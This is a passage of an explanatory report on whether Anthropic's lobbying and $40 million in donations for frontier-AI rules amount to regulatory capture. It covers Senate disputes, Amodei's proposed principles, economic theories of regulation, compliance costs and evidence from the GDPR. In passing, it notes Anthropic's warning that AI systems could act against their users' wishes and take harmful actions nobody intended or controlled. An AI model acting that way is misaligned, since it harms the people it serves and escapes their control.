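Warner brought his bill to the Senate floor on September 29 and asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. He said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. It would require frontier developers to give the board early access, write safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke in favor and pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

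Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said it gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and he warned against legislating hastily. The article doesn't report him objecting that Warner's bill would entrench large developers, although two weeks earlier he had accused their chief executives of wanting that. His complaint about the board is related, since a powerful agency is more valuable to whoever captures it, but it could apply to almost any new regulator.

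Schatz argued that AI companies needed mandatory rules because they could not be trusted. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of maximizing the value of their shares. Anthropic was preparing for an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Like Cruz, Schatz thought commercial motives were shaping AI companies' behavior, but he concluded that Congress should regulate them more.

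Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took a similar view. She called for strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Trahan defended her House bill partly on grounds of openness. It would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, and she argued that people could follow that department's work more easily than the work of the national security agencies. Public decision-making would make regulatory capture easier to notice, though it would not prevent it. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill because it would override state laws.

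### Moreno's letter to Amodei

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised a different complaint about Anthropic on October 5. He asked Amodei how he could invite Americans to put their savings into the company while warning that its product might kill them. He cited Coxon's resignation and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. He also cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI would go "really, really badly". Moreno wrote that Amodei's instinct was to "wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

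Moreno's letter fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei's warnings would help Anthropic's business if they led to rules that kept out competitors, but Moreno thought they were at odds with selling its shares. Both could be true, because a warning might deter investors now and bring helpful rules later. However, Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times revenue, as Stan reports. The warnings can't have frightened investors much at that price, so Amodei's willingness to repeat them before the share sale is only weak evidence that he was sacrificing money.

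Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve people's lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI attacks. He said that dealing with the risks of frontier AI did not require a pause in development. He didn't ask for a law on small competitors or any new safety rule.

### Warren and Blumenthal's letter to the administration

In the same week, Democratic Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. They described objections by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI executives to mandatory government evaluation, as well as later changes that they attributed to other companies. According to 李, the senators cited press reports that officials cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 after Zuckerberg and Musk took their concerns to Trump.

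The two senators were just as critical of the White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. They cited reports that Zuckerberg had played a central part in producing it and that Jensen Huang had helped bring in other companies. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the senators answered that it could not replace legally binding rules.

If the reports are accurate, Anthropic helped defeat a federal review that could have delayed or blocked its rivals' models. A company trying to use regulation to shut out competitors would have had some reason to welcome such a review. But the review would also have delayed Anthropic's own models, so its executives could have opposed it out of self-interest. They may also have accepted the principle of a review but objected to the details.

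The senators gave the administration until October 19 to hand over drafts of the June executive order, records of its meetings and correspondence with technology companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups and academics. The records could help settle the matter because they would show what each company had requested, which the press reports cited by the senators could not fully establish.

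### Lawmakers' ties to the political networks

Public First's network is known to have helped sitting members including Foushee and Ricketts in 2026. Cruz, Hawley and Moreno won six-year terms in 2024, so they had no 2026 races for either network to spend on. They could still have other ties to the networks, such as donations from the networks' backers to their campaign committees or support in an earlier election.

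## What does Anthropic say the money is for?

Anthropic says it gave the $40 million to build support for rules on the most powerful AI models. It believes these models could cause catastrophic harm, and it says "vast resources" were already going to groups that oppose such rules. In his essays, Amodei adds that competition puts a company at a disadvantage for being careful on its own, so the law has to bind every frontier developer. Neither donation announcement mentions competition, but without that point it is hard to see why Anthropic needs a law rather than just its own safety policies.

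### The argument in five steps

Anthropic's announcements and Amodei's essays together make this argument:

1. The most powerful AI models could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the models act against their users' wishes.
2. Safety work takes time and money, and a developer that does it alone may lose business to one that doesn't.
3. Voluntary promises are not enough, because a company can refuse to make them or later drop them.
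4. A law that binds all frontier developers solves this by imposing the same duties on each of them.
5. Opponents of such a law were already spending heavily, so its supporters need money too.

In February, Anthropic wrote that people were already using AI to automate cyberattacks and might in future use it to help make dangerous weapons. It also warned that AI systems could take harmful actions that their users neither intended nor controlled. By July it had a stronger example in Claude Mythos Preview, which had found software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic said it had released the model only to selected cyber defenders so that they could fix the flaws first. Its evidence is therefore much better for cyberattacks than for weapons, which it described only as a possibility.

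In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses". If so, a campaign for new laws has to start before anyone has built the models that most need regulating.

The second step is about incentives. If Anthropic held back a model for three months of testing while OpenAI released a similar one, some customers would switch to OpenAI, and Anthropic would have less money to train its next model. OpenAI would run the same risk if it waited and Anthropic didn't. Both companies might prefer that both test, but neither wants to go first. In September, Amodei called this a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf agrees on this point, although he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

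Amodei also argues that self-regulation is not enough. He wrote in November that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He disagrees with Speaker Johnson, who said in September that AI companies could police themselves.

However, Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls such effects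 "very strong". The stronger they are, the less need there is for a law, though Amodei thinks the race to the bottom is also real.

He admits that although being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, it also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who wants stricter AI rules, gives this problem more weight. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate. He thinks Anthropic is helping to create the competitive pressure that it wants the law to relieve.

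### What the donations support

In February, Anthropic listed four priorities that Public First Action would promote:

- transparency rules that show the public how frontier companies manage risks;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at the most immediate serious risks, which it named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

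The second $20 million came with a much more demanding agenda than the first. By July, Anthropic had decided that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wanted governments to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that broke the rules, and be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Frontier developers would have to test such models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and keep their systems secure.

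Anthropic also asked for action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It argues for this and for export controls mainly on national security grounds. But both measures would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, so they would benefit the company whatever its reasons.

Anthropic did not name the groups that had received "vast resources". Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), citing The New York Times, said this probably referred to Leading the Future. Pigman writes in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's 2024 campaign against candidates skeptical of cryptocurrency, and that Anthropic donated because it feared the same would happen with AI.

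But the $40 million is an odd way to oppose the super PAC Leading the Future, since Anthropic says that none of it can be used to influence an election, even to defend a candidate the super PAC attacks. The money can pay for a campaign about AI regulation. But in February Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If most people already agree, it is not obvious why anyone should spend $40 million persuading them.

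Anthropic gave a better reason in July, when it said it was trying to "raise the salience" of the debate. People can favor AI rules without caring enough for it to affect their vote, and respondents to a survey from before the summer ranked AI low in importance. Anthropic also wrote that it needed "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures. It hopes to change what candidates promise, though it may not be paying to get anyone elected.

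### Replies to the capture charge

Anthropic gave its fullest reply before either donation. On October 21, 2025, days after Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, Amodei published a statement about "inaccurate claims". He didn't name Sacks, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) presented the statement as a response to him.

Amodei's main example was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he wrote that Anthropic backed this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He also said that damaging startups "makes no sense for us" because Anthropic worked with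 tens of thousands of them and they were among its most important customers.

This answer is convincing about startups that build products on Claude, but less so about companies that train their own models. Anthropic could want as many customers and as few competitors as possible, as most companies do.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, replied to Sacks on X that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Clark's reply addresses Sacks's complaint about state laws, but not whether a federal standard would favor Anthropic.

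Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was behind those laws. It noted that OpenAI had said it was "pleased" with the California law and that Meta had called it a step in the right direction. These comments suggest that neither company saw the law as a serious threat, but they don't show that either wanted it, since companies often praise laws they failed to stop.

As for "fear-mongering", Amodei has argued against "doomerism", by which he means both treating disaster as inevitable and thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei), he calls for a careful discussion of the risks. He does try to write that way, but he could still overestimate the dangers.

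In February, Anthropic denied trying to hold back smaller developers and said that transparency rules should exempt them. It did not repeat the denial in July, when it was asking for much more than transparency. It addressed its July proposals to "frontier AI developers", which suggests that it still meant to exempt small companies, but whether they would be exempt depends on the text of its proposed rules.

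Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Cruz's and Hawley's remarks of September 2026, and it had no pressing need to, since neither senator had named the company. It was probably not surprised by the charge. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that the company's new proposals would bring more accusations of trying "to lock in its own dominance".

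### The November 30 essay

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on November 30, 2026, eleven weeks after the first. He set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
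3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

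The table compares these principles with what Anthropic asked for when it announced its donations.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | How companies manage risks | Test findings as well | Serious incidents as well |
| Outside checks | Not mentioned | Independent evaluation | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Power to block a model | Not mentioned | Before deployment | Also during training and internal use |
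| Pace of development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Waiting period and industry-wide limits |
| State laws | Preempt only if Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Support for several state transparency laws | States free to go further in most areas |

In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had already listed four risks that outside testers should examine, including AI that speeds up AI research. He compared the testing to the inspections that aircraft must pass. By November he thought testing for AI that speeds up AI research was not enough.

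Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. Under the competition argument, one would expect this gap, because a company that waits falls behind unless its rivals wait too. The gap would also suit a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much.

The position on state laws changed too. In October 2025 Amodei had called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws", though he opposed banning state laws without a federal alternative. He now wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The leaked draft bill of October 2026 took a position between the two. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft turned the company's June framework into legislative language and that preemption should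 be narrow. He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. His comments appear in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the draft was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

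If states can add their own rules, Anthropic and every other developer those rules cover will have more laws to comply with. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic only wants the rules that cost it least. But it wouldn't satisfy Sacks, who was complaining about state laws.

Amodei also wrote that a company that complies with AI regulation should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care, which is the opposite of what a company would ask for if it wanted regulation to protect it from liability.

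It is unclear why Anthropic became more ambitious. The company cites the speed of AI progress, but politics had also changed. Safety advocates had attacked its draft bill in October, and in November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with control beginning in January, which made a stricter law more plausible. The election can't fully explain the change, since Amodei had already called for slower development in September. Cimino said in October that some of those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

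The essay has persuaded few people outside the company. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" and described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on all frontier companies. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but thought he did little to justify his confidence that careful companies could make the risks very small.

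### A real danger does not make a good rule

Anthropic could be right about the danger and still propose a bad rule. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have asked a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz objected that the developer would pick the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, developers would have paid for evaluations that might miss the models the law was supposed to stop.

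Anthropic could also profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. A company that makes sprinklers earns more when a city tightens its fire code, but the fires are still real. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published his November essay. Investors may have thought the rules would help the company, or the shares may just have been recovering after falling below their initial sale price of $83 the week before, but neither explanation is evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

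If Amodei is right that careful companies lose business to careless ones, Anthropic should expect to gain from the law he wants, because a common rule would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic could therefore support the law out of sincere concern or self-interest, and his argument can't show which motive was behind the donations. Any business it gained this way would also come mostly from other frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Google, rather than from startups.

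The argument is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to exempt small developers. If one careless company can endanger the public, an exemption is safe only while small companies can't build dangerous models. Once they can, lawmakers must either extend the rules to them or accept the kind of gap that Amodei says the law must close.

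## How can a safety rule favor a large company over a small one?

A safety rule favors a large company over a small one if complying takes a bigger share of the small company's income, or if the rule stops new competitors from starting up. Either effect can be unintended. A rule can also help small companies, for example by applying only to the largest developers, or by giving customers a reason to trust a company they have never heard of.

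### Three theories of who gains from regulation

The idea behind the charge against Anthropic dates back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry with political power would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. In banking, one of his examples, American officials could refuse deposit insurance to new banks, and by his account they had used that power to cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 percent.

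Stigler also studied a rule with a plausible public purpose. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Both concern for the roads and commercial interests shaped the states' limits. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where roads were better, where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

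A large drug company can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can, so a rule requiring that proof can favor the large company. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition.

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require a period of losses, and it pays even if the rivals survive. Their closest example to the AI dispute is a mandatory product standard, which they said might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading company.

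Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones. Suppose a rule adds m to what it costs a small company to produce one more unit, and adds c to the dominant company's average cost. The small companies produce less, so the price rises. The dominant company profits if the price rises by more than c, which happens when

c < m ÷ (1 + d ÷ (f × (1 − s)))

Here s is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by d percent and the small companies raise their output by f percent. With made-up values of s = 0.6, d = 1 and f = 2, the right-hand side is m ÷ 2.25. A rule that cost small companies $9 a unit would benefit the dominant company if its own cost rose by less than $4 a unit.

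AI fits this theory imperfectly. Testing a model for dangers costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so the test adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. Testing would raise prices only if some developers gave up or never started. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* extended the theory to this kind of expense, which earlier work had mostly ignored. AI also has no single dominant company. If a rule kept newcomers out, Anthropic would share the benefit with OpenAI and Google, which gives it less reason to pay by itself to get the rule passed.

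Bruce Yandle explained why such rules are popular. While reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council in the 1970s, he was surprised that people in the affected industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* compared supporters of regulation to supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists want these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers want them because their legal competitors have to close.

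In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger, although a company could be both at once. In the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker, who heads the advocacy group American Commitment, accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by endorsing new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. He did not estimate what any of these would cost a smaller company.

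### Fixed costs: an illustrative example

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. The table shows this burden as a share of yearly revenue for three imaginary companies, with and without an exemption for those with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
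| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company bears a burden 100 times as heavy as the largest. The exemption shifts the heaviest burden to the company that has just crossed the threshold. Either way, the burden on Anthropic would be very small, because $5 million is less than 0.01 percent of its yearly revenue at the pace of its third quarter of 2026.

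The exemption also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to cover the $5 million in new costs. That is a small obstacle for a company doubling in size every year but a more serious one for a company growing by 3 percent.

American employment data show a similar pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated the share of each company's wage bill that went to employees doing regulatory work between 2002 and 2014. The share at companies with around 500 employees was about 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies. It was also 18 percent higher than at large companies, according to *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* in The Regulatory Review. That article lists fixed costs, rules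 that vary with company size, and uneven enforcement as possible causes. Fortune (2024) similarly concluded that exemptions help small companies enter a market but make it harder for them to expand.

The study covers all regulation, so it can't isolate the effect of any one exemption. It also omits the work of outside lawyers and accountants. A Cato Institute brief on the research cites surveys that put spending on outside advisers at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. The omission is therefore minor on average, but small companies probably rely more on outside help, so the study may understate their burden.

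Revenue is a poor measure of what some AI developers can afford. A startup that has raised $1 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt under the imaginary law, although it could easily pay $5 million. A threshold based on computing power takes in companies with less money as chips improve and training gets cheaper. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). To keep companies with less money exempt, some bills, including one that California's governor vetoed in 2024, also set a minimum training cost.

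### Delay, legal risk, standards and customers

If a law makes developers wait for approval, a small company may run out of money first. A startup with nine months of cash would use up a third of it during a 90-day review, while a large developer could keep selling its previous models. Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews and the delays they caused made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. But a large developer loses more money for each day it waits.

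Vague rules are also harder on small companies, because legal advice costs them more relative to their revenue. The bill that became New York's RAISE Act at first barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, objected that a developer could pass an independent audit and still break this rule. He calculated that fines could reach $5 million to $15 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. These fines grow with the size of the project, so they are no harsher in proportion for a small developer. But a small developer might decide not to release a model rather than risk a lawsuit over what "unreasonable" means, which a large company can survive.

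Large companies can also influence the standards themselves. In Yandle's oldest example, London's weavers obtained a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions, so weavers elsewhere had to change their cloth while the Londoners did not. Something similar may be happening in AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A frontier developer that already tests its models and publishes the results has little left to do under such a law, while a newcomer has to set up its testing and reporting from scratch.

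Standards based on a large company's methods may still be good ones. Lawmakers have good reasons to start from methods that someone has already tried, and the companies that train frontier models have the most experience testing them. The risk for smaller developers is that a law might require one company's method when a cheaper one would work as well.

Finally, customers may prefer certified suppliers even if the law doesn't require certification. Miles Brundage, who promotes independent audits of AI companies, told The Decoder that insurers could demand an independent evaluation before they cover businesses that rely heavily on AI. A small developer exempt from the law might then still need the evaluation to win those businesses as customers. This could happen even without a safety law, since insurers and large customers can set their own conditions.

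### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on these effects in technology markets comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to small websites as well as to Google, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, host videos and measure traffic. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. When the law took effect, websites sharply cut their use of vendors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. The table shows the changes from before the law.

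| | One week after the law took effect | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that websites' choices had caused it, not users' choices. They suggest that a website may pick a large vendor because it has a better product or because it seems less likely to get the website into legal trouble. This preference for trusted suppliers benefited two companies that regulators were investigating at the time.

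The study's early results are more reliable than its later ones, because use of vendors had already been growing for years and there was no unaffected group of websites to show what would have happened without the law. European regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may only show that websites stopped worrying about fines. The study's data cover market shares but not prices.

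Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the European Union with those in the United States and the rest of the world. They found that European companies also received fewer investments and less money after the law took effect, with the largest drop among newer companies and those that depend on data. A PR Newswire release on a related analysis by Jia and Wagman reported drops of 26.1 percent in monthly deals and 33.8 percent in the average amount raised per deal.

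Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, later focused on American investors, using data from 2014 to 2019. The think tank ITIF (2025) reports that the data covered nearly 100,000 deals, and that after the law took effect American investors led 21 percent fewer deals in the European Union, relative to the United States. The comparison with the United States helps rule out a general slump in venture investment as the cause, but not other changes in Europe at the same time. A fall in investment also doesn't show that Google or any other large company gained from it.

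O'Keefe and Frazier cite another working paper, which found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear. Some of those apps may have misused personal data.

These studies show that a law with a popular purpose can, at least for a while, shift business toward large companies and investment away from new ones. But the GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data. A frontier AI law that exempted small developers would spare them the direct costs, though they might still lose customers who preferred a certified supplier. So the GDPR is a better guide to what would happen if the exemption were missing or too narrow.

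Evidence from banking is weaker. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman argues that the costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to close. But the number of banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law can explain only part of the decline.

### What would a frontier AI law cost?

Published estimates suggest that testing and reporting would cost a frontier developer very little compared with training a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation in Europe. It included internal tests, outside evaluation, technical documents and quality management, and assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend at least three months on each model.

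The total cost of complying is about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34 percent of an investment of roughly €61 million. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of nearly €2 billion. The investment grows about 33-fold, but the cost of complying less than doubles. As a share of investment, the smaller developer's cost is therefore about 19 times as high, though still small.

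The Future Society wanted stricter rules and called its figures rough, since nobody had yet written the technical standards. But Rinehart, who opposes such laws, also arrived at low costs. He used several AI models to estimate the hours of work that the RAISE bill, before its amendments, would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study he cites elsewhere, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Estimates from AI models are weak evidence, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 3 percent of that training cost.

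Estimates for a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden vary more widely. The Commerce Department expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is about 333 hours per company. At the same hourly wage, that is about $33,500. Peko Wan, the head of a payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Trade associations also said the official figure was too low. Rinehart notes that agencies often rely on the judgment of individual staff for such estimates and rarely check them afterwards.

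Critics of AI regulation sometimes quote a much higher figure, that complying with Europe's AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats this figure, which comes from a study by the think tank CEPS. When another group applied the 17 percent to all investment in AI, CEPS (2021) objected that the main costs apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the study assumed were about 10 percent of the total. The figure also doesn't subtract what companies would have spent anyway. The high-risk rules cover how companies use AI in sensitive areas, not how frontier developers test their models.

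Small companies have more reason to worry about laws on the use of AI than about frontier laws. For example, California's privacy rules on automated decisions could apply to up to 52,326 businesses. The state's economists estimated that each would pay $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year for programming work alone. That is far less than a frontier developer would pay, but the rules could apply to many businesses that have never trained a model.

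All these estimates predate Anthropic's proposals of July and November 2026, which would let the government block models and put outside experts inside companies. The estimates count hours of work but not the sales a developer loses while it waits for approval or after a refusal. For a small developer with one product, a refusal could cost more than all the paperwork.

AI itself could reduce the cost of complying. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the testing, monitoring and report writing that AI laws require, though not tasks such as guarding a data center. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the work cheaply, which would reduce the advantage of large companies. The two say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, so their proposal may have wider appeal than most. One drawback is that a startup would probably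 have to rent this AI, quite possibly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How a rule can help small companies

European startups and other small companies were among those who objected in 2023 to exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act, according to The Future Society. Many small companies build products on models they can't inspect. If the developer has to test the model and document the results, these companies have less to check themselves and can more easily reassure their customers. A certificate can also help an unknown developer compete with a famous one, if the unknown developer can afford to get it.

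Regulation also creates business for new companies. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of vendors that help with privacy more than doubled after the GDPR took effect, while every other type of vendor lost customers at first. A frontier law could similarly benefit independent evaluators of AI models, though that would not help a small developer paying for the evaluation.

One national standard would help small companies if it replaced several state laws that already applied to them. Suppose five state laws each cost $1 million a year to follow and a single federal law costs $2 million. Replacing the state laws would save a company $3 million a year, which is 6 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.06 percent for one with $5 billion. Reducing companies' compliance costs is one of the US government's stated goals for a federal framework, according to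 CSIS. But a startup exempt from the state laws would save nothing, and would be worse off if the federal law covered it.

Small companies can also have more political influence than their size suggests. Stigler found that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest 3.8 percent. He thought politicians tend to give small companies more than their share when an industry has many of them. AI has thousands of startups, but few small companies train frontier models, so lawmakers may hear much less from the developers a safety law would affect most.

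The simplest way to protect small companies is to put the heaviest duties only on the largest ones. This reverses the theory of raising rivals' costs, because making only the large companies' products more expensive gives small companies room to gain customers. New York's amended RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both do this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

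Some duties under SB 53, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model, apply to all frontier developers regardless of revenue, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A startup with almost no revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP therefore has to publish the report, but doesn't have to meet the additional requirements for large developers.

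## Which companies would Anthropic's proposed federal rules cover?

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, would probably cover about five of the largest AI developers and leave out ordinary startups. Whether it would cover mid-sized developers such as Mistral and Cohere is less clear, because the figures needed to determine this are missing. A draft bill based on the framework leaked in October, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three tougher proposals.

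### The coverage threshold

Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to any developer that meets both of these conditions:

1. It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The law covers a developer that meets the computing condition and either the revenue condition or the research spending condition. A bank that earns billions using other companies' models is exempt because it doesn't meet the computing condition. A laboratory that trains a huge model with $300 million of investors' money and has few customers is exempt because it meets neither the revenue condition nor the research spending condition.

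A revenue threshold alone would miss well-funded startups with no sales. Under the spending condition, such a startup would have to comply once it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

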